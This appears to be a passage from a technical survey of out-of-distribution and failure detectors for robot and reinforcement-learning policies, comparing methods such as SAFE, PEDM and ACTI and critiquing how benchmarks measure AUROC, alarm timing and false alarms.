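The first term measures how much information the internal numbers contain about the correct action, and the second measures how much they contain about the observation. The constant β controls how strongly training discourages keeping information about the observation. In practice, the second term becomes a penalty on how far the distribution of the internal numbers deviates from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The anomaly score is this deviation, measured by the KL divergence. For one internal number with mean μ and variance 1, the score is μ²/2, so a mean of 0.5 gives 0.125 and a mean of 3 gives 4.5.

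Training keeps the deviation small for familiar images, and Wang and colleagues expect unfamiliar ones to deviate more. But the penalty applies only to training images, so a new wall color could still change the network's internal numbers. A familiar observation can also score high if it strongly affects the choice of action, because the internal numbers have to deviate from the standard curve to convey that information.

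The test used 180 recordings of ten seconds each. Half were normal, and half contained a problem from the eighth second onward: a blacked-out camera, a blocked path or a moving obstacle at close range. Half of the recordings came from new offices and gardens, and the others from new places that resembled the training data. The version with memory of earlier images was clearly better at detecting problems than autoencoders, random network distillation and a density model. In one error, it raised an alarm too early because of chairs and tables.

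This partly tests whether the detector ignores harmless novelty, since a detector that reacted to every new office would have raised many false alarms. But the results don't separate the new offices and gardens from the more familiar places, and the researchers did not change the color or lighting of a known place.

InFeR also creates a heatmap of the image regions that raised the score, which the robot uses to turn away from the problem or back up. If several attempts fail, the robot asks for help. In 20 real trials per type of problem, the version with memory detected every blocked path and 90% of close moving obstacles. It handled 85% of the moving obstacles correctly, compared with 55% when it chose its recovery actions at random. After retraining, the success rate in ordinary navigation stayed at 90% on one task and fell from 90% to 80% on another.

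### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that follow written instructions. These policies often receive tasks that were not in their training data, and they succeed on 30–60% of attempts at them, compared with 80–90% on familiar tasks. Because many of these attempts still succeed, *SAFE* calls it overly restrictive to treat every unseen scenario as a failure.

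The SAFE detector is a small network that turns the policy's internal features into a failure score. It trains on successful and failed runs of several tasks, with one label per run. The researchers then tested it on other tasks, using three policies in simulation:

| Detector | Average AUROC, tasks used in training | Average AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simplest version | 0.81 | 0.78 |
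| Distance to nearest neighbors (cosine) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |

SAFE has almost no advantage over a nearest-neighbor distance on familiar tasks, but it does better on new tasks, where the distance measures lose more accuracy than SAFE does. All the detectors in this table used both failed and successful runs. The distance measures, for example, subtract the distance to past failures from the distance to past successes. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of learning which features matter, but it is little evidence of the benefit of having failures to learn from.

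Collecting failed runs takes work. The experiment on a real robot arm used 780 runs, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. The paper did not test harmless visual changes separately.

### Is the robot still making progress?

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, describe a detector that needs no failed runs. They found that a weighted sum of the internal numbers of π₀.₅, a recent vision-language-action model, can estimate how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They fit the weights on successful demonstrations. The anomaly score compares this estimate with the clock:

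V(t) = τ_pred − (1 − t/T̄)

Here τ_pred is the estimated fraction of the task remaining, t is the current step and T̄ is the task's usual length. If a task usually takes 100 steps, 0.4 of it should remain at step 60. A robot that has stalled with 0.8 remaining at that step gets a score of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

A robot that is merely slow can get the same score. At step 130 with 0.1 remaining, the score is 0.1 − (1 − 1.3) = 0.4, although the robot is about to finish. Part of the detector's success may therefore come from elapsed time. The comparison did not include a simple timer, which would have shown how much.

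In simulation, the researchers disturbed the robot's camera images partway through an episode with noise, a color shift, blur or black patches. SAFE was trained on examples of disturbed episodes. The table shows how well each detector distinguished disturbed episodes from normal ones.

| Detector | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new kinds of disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| SAFE, simplest version | 0.92 | 0.89 |
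| SAFE with memory | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | not reported |

SAFE's simplest version did better than the progress score on new tasks but worse on new kinds of disturbance. This fits what each detector learned from, since the progress score used no examples of disturbances and so could not specialize in particular kinds.

The experiment can't show whether the detector ignores harmless changes, because the researchers appear to have labeled every disturbed image as out of distribution. When they scored individual moments, the AUROC was 0.99 for blur but 0.75 for color shifts. They explain that the policy may keep choosing plausible actions that advance the task after a color shift. If the robot keeps working, an operator would want a low detector score, but this test counts it as an error. A fair test would separate the disturbed runs that succeeded from those that failed.

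Another weakness is that a robot can appear to be on schedule while carrying out the wrong task, much like the CoinRun agent whose features left out the moved coin. When the researchers told the robot to pick up a different fruit, it went for the original one in all ten episodes. The progress estimate used for detection also hardly changed when they swapped the object named in the instruction. A second estimate, trained with swapped instructions, did respond to the wording but tracked progress much less accurately.

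### Should a detector look for errors or for novelty?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that safety monitors should look for a model's errors. They define the scope of a model f as the inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A good monitor rejects the inputs outside this set, whether or not they resemble the training data.

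In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier is 93.7% accurate on normal test images and 80.4% accurate on moderately brightened ones. On 1,000 images of each kind, it makes 63 errors on the normal images and 196 on the brightened ones, or 259 in total. A perfect novelty detector would reject all the brightened images and accept all the normal ones. It would catch 196 of the 259 errors (76%) but also discard 804 correct answers.

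Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector on 27 sets of novel images with two networks each. Even when the novel images showed entirely new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. They then compared six real detectors and found that the ranking for detecting novelty differed from the ranking for detecting errors, so the best novelty detector may not be the best error detector.

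They also propose fitting the monitor only on training images that the classifier gets right. This raised the average share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The equivalent for an agent would be to leave failed episodes out of the record of normal behavior.

The argument also appears in aviation research. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies automatic landing from camera images, distinguishes inputs outside a model's scope from novel inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the model's internal features contain the content its predictions normally rely on, and discarding the prediction if they don't. This check could catch an image that looks normal but produces a confident answer for the wrong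 reasons. It would not catch the moved coin, because the features the agent relied on were still present.

Guérin and colleagues consider errors easy to measure because test images come with labels. For an agent, the closest equivalent is to run whole episodes and record the outcome. This works in a simulator, but it gives only one label per episode and doesn't identify the action that caused a failure. The outcome also depends on the policy, so the labels have to be collected again after retraining.

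### Why keep novelty detection?

The case for novelty detection is that nobody can verify in advance how a policy will perform in an unanticipated situation. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) distinguish a change in the data from the limits of a model's competence, and they favor monitoring robots for competence. But they say developers generally can't identify every aspect of the environment that affects a robot's learned components. Measures of a model's confidence can also become unreliable when the data change.

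A failure detector has the same problem, since it is usually a trained model too. The monitor that Mahato and Ren trained on failures caused by a black rectangle became much less accurate when the image jittered instead. In an unfamiliar situation, a low failure score may mean the policy is doing well or the detector doesn't recognize the problem. A novelty score can at least indicate that the failure detector is being used outside the conditions it was tested in.

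Novelty detectors provide little assurance on their own. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) says that it is often impossible to ensure that a system is used only within its intended scope, so developers need a way to detect use outside it. But they can measure only the false alarm rate of a general novelty detector, because its detection rate depends on future situations for which they have no representative data.

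The paper makes an exception for specific, foreseeable violations. Suppose a driving system is approved only for Germany, half of its out-of-scope use happens abroad, and a location check catches 99% of those cases. The check then catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope use, and developers can include that figure in a safety argument. The estimate of half still relies on expert judgment about how people will use the car.

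## Do good detection scores mean timely and justified alarms?

A high AUROC doesn't show whether a detector's score rises before an accident or after it. In 2024, Haider and colleagues tested three detectors on a simulated robot arm, measuring both AUROC and how many accidents their alarms could have prevented. The detectors looked much better on AUROC than on accident prevention.

### A bigger box and a sphere

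The arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and it must pick up a box from a table and move it to a goal. The policy trained for three million steps with a single box, though the box's starting place and the goal changed from episode to episode. At each step, the policy receives 25 numbers that describe the position and motion of the gripper and the box, along with the goal, but no images.

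Haider and colleagues froze the policy and ran 100 episodes in the original environment and in each of five altered ones. They counted an accident when the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from a height of more than 10 centimeters.

| Scenario | Successful episodes | Episodes with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 99 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
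| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 |
| Box slides at 0.25 meters per second | 44 | 68 |

The bigger box caused far more failures than the sphere, which contradicts Fraunhofer's intuition about stacking toy cubes. This agent saw no images, so the experiment can't show how a camera-based detector would treat either object.

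Task success also did not guarantee safety. With the heavy box, 30 episodes had an accident but only 18 failed, so in at least 12 episodes the arm dropped the box and still delivered it.

### High scores for recognizing the changes

The first detector measures the distance to the nearest recorded state. The second, a recurrent network (an LSTM), predicts the next several states from earlier ones. The third, PEDM, predicts the next state from the current state and action. All three used 100 normal episodes as their record of training conditions.

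For the AUROC test, Haider and colleagues labeled every time step in an altered environment as out of distribution. The average AUROC was 0.90 for nearest states and PEDM, and 0.89 for the LSTM. All three methods scored 0.99 on the big box but only 0.76 to 0.78 on the heavy box.

The figures for the heavy box are lower partly because the steps before contact are labeled anomalous, even though the box behaves like any other until the gripper touches it. Suppose the arm spends 40% of each episode reaching for the box. Even a detector that recognized every later step perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, because it could only guess before contact.

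### Could the alarm have prevented the accident?

To find the deadline for a useful alarm, Haider and colleagues replayed each episode that had ended in an accident:

1. Restore the exact starting conditions and let the trained policy act until one step before the accident.
2. Switch to the fallback policy, which holds the arm still.
3. If the accident still happens, replay the episode and switch one step earlier.
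4. Stop at the first switch that prevents the accident. This is the last moment at which an alarm would have been in time.

Stopping the arm could have prevented 151 of the 198 accidents. The average warning needed to prevent an accident this way ranged from 10 steps near the table's edge to 20 steps for the sliding box.

The thresholds were set so that 1% of normal time steps exceed them. An alarm before the deadline counted as a true positive, and a late or missing alarm counted as a false negative. The false positive rate appears to be the share of accident-free altered episodes in which the detector raised an alarm.

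| Scenario | Accidents flagged in time, nearest states | Accidents flagged in time, PEDM | Other episodes flagged, nearest states | Other episodes flagged, PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 83% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Heavy box | 10% | 43% | 40% | 56% |
| Sphere | 58% | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 92% | 75% | 86% | 52% |
| Sliding box | 18% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 52% | 65% | 85% | 81% |

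The LSTM's averages were 55% and 84%. On the sphere, the three detectors had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98, but PEDM flagged 81% of the accidents in time and the nearest-state detector only 58%. The nearest-state detector and the LSTM often raised the alarm after the sphere had fallen.

The true positive rates somewhat understate the detectors' performance, because they seem to include accidents that no alarm could have prevented. Near the table's edge, the rates of 75% and 92% match 9 and 11 of all 12 accidents, while no whole number of the 11 preventable accidents gives either percentage. When only preventable accidents are counted, the average rates rise to about 61% for nearest states, 68% for the LSTM and 78% for PEDM.

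Some of the false positives were also useful alarms. With the big box, 48 episodes had no accident, but the arm delivered the box in at most 14 of them. PEDM flagged 47 of the 48. An operator who wants the box delivered would welcome most of those alarms, although they count as false because nothing fell.

The alarms are harder to justify near the table's edge. PEDM flagged about 46 of the 88 episodes without an accident, and the arm delivered the box in at least 35 of those flagged episodes. If each alarm had stopped the arm before delivery, the alarms would have prevented 9 accidents but also at least 35 deliveries.

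All these rates depend on the fallback policy as well as the detector. Holding the arm still could prevent only 27 of the 68 accidents with the sliding box, presumably because the box keeps moving by itself. A fallback policy that caught the box, or lowered it gently to the table, might still prevent accidents when started later in the episode. The same detector would then raise more of its alarms in time.

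### Scores that rise when nothing is wrong

The arm's environment was already different at the first step. In many other tests, a disturbance begins partway through an episode, and researchers compare the detector's scores before and after it begins. A detector can get a high AUROC on this comparison even if it doesn't respond to the disturbance.

Suppose a detector's score rises steadily from 1 at the start of every normal episode to 5 at step 500. A disturbance begins at step 166 but doesn't affect the score. Every step from 166 on scores higher than every earlier step, so the AUROC is 1.0.

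A matched-time comparison removes this effect. OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag and colleagues, July 2026) pairs each disturbed LunarLander episode with an undisturbed twin that uses the same random seed, then compares their scores at step 300. In the example, both scores are 3.4, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the rise does not count as detection.

The study tested eight detectors on nine disturbances, with twenty disturbed episodes for each. To measure how much scores drift during an episode, it also took undisturbed episodes and labeled everything after step 166 as anomalous. A detector unaffected by time should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test. One detector, which measures how quickly the lander's path moves away from similar recorded paths, reached 0.81. Five others, including PEDM, were between 0.64 and 0.68. A detector based on how common each state is had an AUROC of 0.38, because its scores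 tended to fall during an episode.

The path-based detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues matched scores by time. PEDM's fell only from 0.94 to 0.87, and PEDM ranked first.

Two episodes matched by time can still differ in other ways. If an engine sticks, the lander may be tumbling at step 300 while the lander in the other episode stands on the landing pad. The best detector for this fault, with an AUROC of 0.92, measured only how common the lander's states were. It detects the states that result from the fault, which may be too late to help. Mittag and colleagues caution that its score doesn't mean it can identify an engine fault.

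In actual use, an operator also has no matching undisturbed run for comparison, so the drift remains. One remedy is a threshold that changes over the episode. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) calculates such a threshold from the scores of successful runs, for robots that follow written instructions. This works best if new episodes keep to the usual schedule. If a robot starts its task late, the detector will compare its first movement with scores from a later stage of normal runs.

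### The best ranking and the slowest alarms

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a disturbance and the first alarm after it. OOD-RL-Bench allows 334 steps for detection and counts an episode without an alarm as the full 334. PEDM had the best average AUROC but also the longest average delay of the eight detectors, at 272 steps. The table shows some of the disturbances.

| Disturbance | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | FPR95 | Average delay | Shortest delay of any detector |
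|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the readings | Time-series features | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck engine | State density | 0.92 | 51% | 45 | 32 |
| Exaggerated movements | PEDM | 0.93 | 17% | 297 | 27 |
| Exaggeration that grows gradually | PEDM | 0.87 | 49% | 326 | 81 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.70 | 85% | 323 | 73 |
| Exaggeration only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.64 | 88% | 334 | 146 |

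The cause is PEDM's threshold, which is the highest score on held-out normal data. A single rough touchdown in those data could set the threshold too high to detect most faults. During a fault, PEDM's scores were usually above those of the undisturbed twin but below the threshold. When movements were exaggerated throughout, the detector based on time-series features had an AUROC of 0.90, almost the same as PEDM's, but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

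A short delay can be misleading too. For the disturbance tied to the main engine, the fastest detector was a cumulative sum, which took 146 steps to raise an alarm. Its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would take about 96 steps on average, so the cumulative sum's alarms may have had little to do with the disturbance.

Römer and colleagues warned of this problem in 2026, noting that a detector can have a low detection time because it flags every run immediately. In their 2025 work on robots that imitate demonstrations, Römer and colleagues had combined accuracy and speed in one number. With TPR for the share of failed runs flagged, TNR for the share of successful runs left alone and DT for the fraction of the episode that passes before a correct alarm, it is approximately

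½ · (TPR · (1 − DT) + TNR)

A detector that flags every run at the first step gets ½ · (1 + 0) = 0.5. A detector that identifies every failure correctly, but only at the last step, also gets ½ · (0 + 1) = 0.5. The paper's own detector reached 0.65.

The choice of threshold strongly affected how many failures that detector caught, how early it caught them, and how often it raised false alarms. With the more sensitive threshold, it caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the episode, but also flagged 35% of successful runs. With a stricter threshold, it flagged only 16% of successful runs, but it caught 72% of failures and the average alarm came 47% of the way through.

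### Can an alarm come too early?

The formula gives full credit for an alarm at the first step of a run that fails much later, even if the alarm was a lucky guess made before anything had gone wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore reviewed 500 recorded runs for each of three robot policies, frame by frame. In the failed runs, they marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. Detectors that learn from one label per run also treat the earlier, normal part of a failed run as failure, which can make their alarms premature.

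*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) applies a similar rule. A failed run counts as detected only if the score exceeds the threshold at or after the marked start of the failure, and any alarm during a successful run counts as false. The threshold is the highest score in 19 successful runs. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, a comparable new successful run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. PEDM's threshold in OOD-RL-Bench is also a maximum, but it is taken over individual steps, so it doesn't give the chance of a false alarm over a whole episode.

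Marking when a failure starts excludes premature alarms but not late ones. A surgical robot's alarm counts as a detection even if it comes after the damage. The replays of the robot arm set a deadline but no earliest time, so they don't exclude premature alarms. A test of timing needs both limits, and they may be close together. The arm needed 19 steps of warning on average to avoid dropping the heavy box, but the weight doesn't affect the readings until the gripper touches the box.

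### Fifteen detectors in six environments

OOD-RL-Bench reported results for a single policy in a single environment. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by the same three researchers, extended the comparison, testing fifteen detectors in six environments: LunarLander, the swinging robot Acrobot, three simulated walking and running robots, and a small version of the video game Breakout. The researchers trained ten policies for each environment and refitted the detectors for each policy, because episodes from the same policy are not independent evidence.

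Their new detector, ACTI, uses two learned models. A forward model gives the probability density q_f of the next state, given the current state and action. A reverse model gives the density q_r of the current state, given the next state and the action. The detector takes the difference of their logarithms:

iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

Some normal transitions, such as a foot hitting the ground, may be hard to predict in either direction. The researchers hoped that subtracting would cancel this shared difficulty and leave a clearer sign of a fault. The detector then measures how far the difference is from its normal value at that point in an episode:

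zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the difference at step t across normal episodes. If μ = 2.0 and σ = 0.5 at step 300, differences of 3.5 and 0.5 both give z = 3. The anomaly score is the average z over the last 20 steps.

In the matched-time comparison, ACTI had the highest average AUROC, at 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and its FPR95 was 13% compared with 22%. It was also about 127 times faster to compute. Its AUROC advantage was greatest for the weakest disturbances (0.923 compared with 0.827) and shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02 for the strongest.

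Removing the reverse model did not significantly change AUROC and made alarms come about two steps earlier, so the researchers recommend the simpler version with only the forward model. Averaging over 20 steps had a much larger effect. For disturbances of medium strength, it raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 but delayed alarms by four steps. That gain is about as large as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which scores one transition at a time. Averaging PEDM's scores in the same way might close much of the gap.

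Adjusting for the time step also helped. Compared with using one mean and standard deviation for the whole episode, it raised AUROC by 0.009 and triggered the alarm 16 steps earlier.

The benefit of using the agent's actions shrank as the testing improved. In a pilot with one policy and comparisons within episodes, actions appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies per environment and comparisons at matched times, the gain was only 0.010. Both the number of policies and the comparison method changed, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference. But drift within an episode can clearly cause false detections. When the researchers compared late steps with early ones in undisturbed episodes, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, "detected" a disturbance that wasn't there.

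PEDM's average delay in this study was 12.5 steps, compared with 272 in OOD-RL-Bench. The two studies used different environments, disturbances and thresholds. The threshold here was the 95th percentile of normal scores rather than the highest normal score, so about 5% of normal steps cause an alarm. That is 25 steps in a 500-step episode, and an agent that stopped at every such alarm would get little done. If alarms occurred independently at random on 5% of steps, the average delay would be about 20 steps, not much longer than PEDM's 12.5 or ACTI's 11.1. This comparison is rough because real false alarms come in runs, which lengthens the wait for the first one.

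The average of 0.958 also excludes the hardest disturbances. It covers only the four kinds whose strength the researchers could control in all six environments: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. Delayed readings didn't meet that criterion, and when the researchers tested them separately in LunarLander, ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68.

### Earlier benchmarks from 2021

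Danesh and Fern built an earlier benchmark from seven simulated environments in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). Four kinds of disturbance affected the sensors, for example by making readings drift or drop to zero, and four affected the dynamics, for example by adding wind or altering gravity. They chose disturbances that wouldn't make the agent crash at once, because a crash is easy to detect and leaves no time for a warning. The disturbances still reduced the reward, which fell in LunarLander from 214 to between 81 and 186.

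Danesh and Fern's detectors predicted future observations and raised an alarm when the errors accumulated. The average delay was 5 to 8 steps, but 9% to 18% of normal steps also caused alarms. Danesh and Fern considered this far too many for practical use and called for an improvement by orders of magnitude. They computed AUROC within each episode, so drift may have affected their figures as well.

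In all seven environments, changes to the dynamics reduced the average reward more than sensor faults did but were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83 compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults. The ranking of detectors therefore depends heavily on how many disturbances of each kind the benchmark includes.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered the physics of two simple balancing tasks and corrupted the images of the video game Pong with noise, blur or coarse pixels. They tested detectors only on the versions in which the trained policy failed, so every alarm in an altered environment was justified.

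The best result was an AUROC of 0.993, for an ensemble on a cart balancing a pole four times the usual length, but the average over five trials was 0.88. On the pendulum task, no detector exceeded 0.73 even in its best trial. The researchers discarded the versions that the policy could handle, so they could not test whether the detectors raise alarms about harmless changes.

### Correct because something changed

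The labels in OOD-RL-Bench and the ACTI study record only whether a disturbance has begun, so a detector can lose points for ignoring a change that the policy handles easily, but not for reacting to it.

For many of the disturbances, it is unknown whether the policy would have coped. For five of the nine in OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues recorded a normal flight of the lander and altered the readings afterward, so the policy never received the altered readings. The same is true of three of the four disturbances behind ACTI's average of 0.958. Altering a recording has the advantage that every detector receives exactly the same data. But if the policy had received the altered readings during the flight, the lander might have crashed or landed normally, and an operator would want the alarm only if it would have crashed.

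Some of the disturbances may also be too easy to detect. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude from the success of their two-feature detector that many kinds of anomaly alter a few basic statistics. The detector could also have succeeded because the tests used artificial noise and sudden shifts, which alter exactly such statistics.

In 2025, Römer and colleagues came closer to testing whether alarms were justified. They changed the sizes of blocks, the positions of targets and the starting shape of a rope, and counted an alarm as correct only if the robot failed. One detector, which measured the distance from groups of familiar observations, raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs. However, the robots learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, and the changes affected the objects and the task more than the appearance of the scene.

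The reinforcement learning benchmarks include almost no harmless visual changes. Danesh and Fern, Haider and colleagues, and Mittag and colleagues all used numerical states without images. The ACTI study used images only in Breakout, as a 10 by 10 grid that a fixed random projection turned into 128 numbers. Its nine disturbances altered the readings, the actions or the dynamics, and none was designed as a harmless change of appearance. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro corrupted full images but kept only the corruptions that made the policy fail. None of these tests includes a change the policy can ignore, such as a repainted wall, so a detector that raised an alarm at every new color would score no worse for it.
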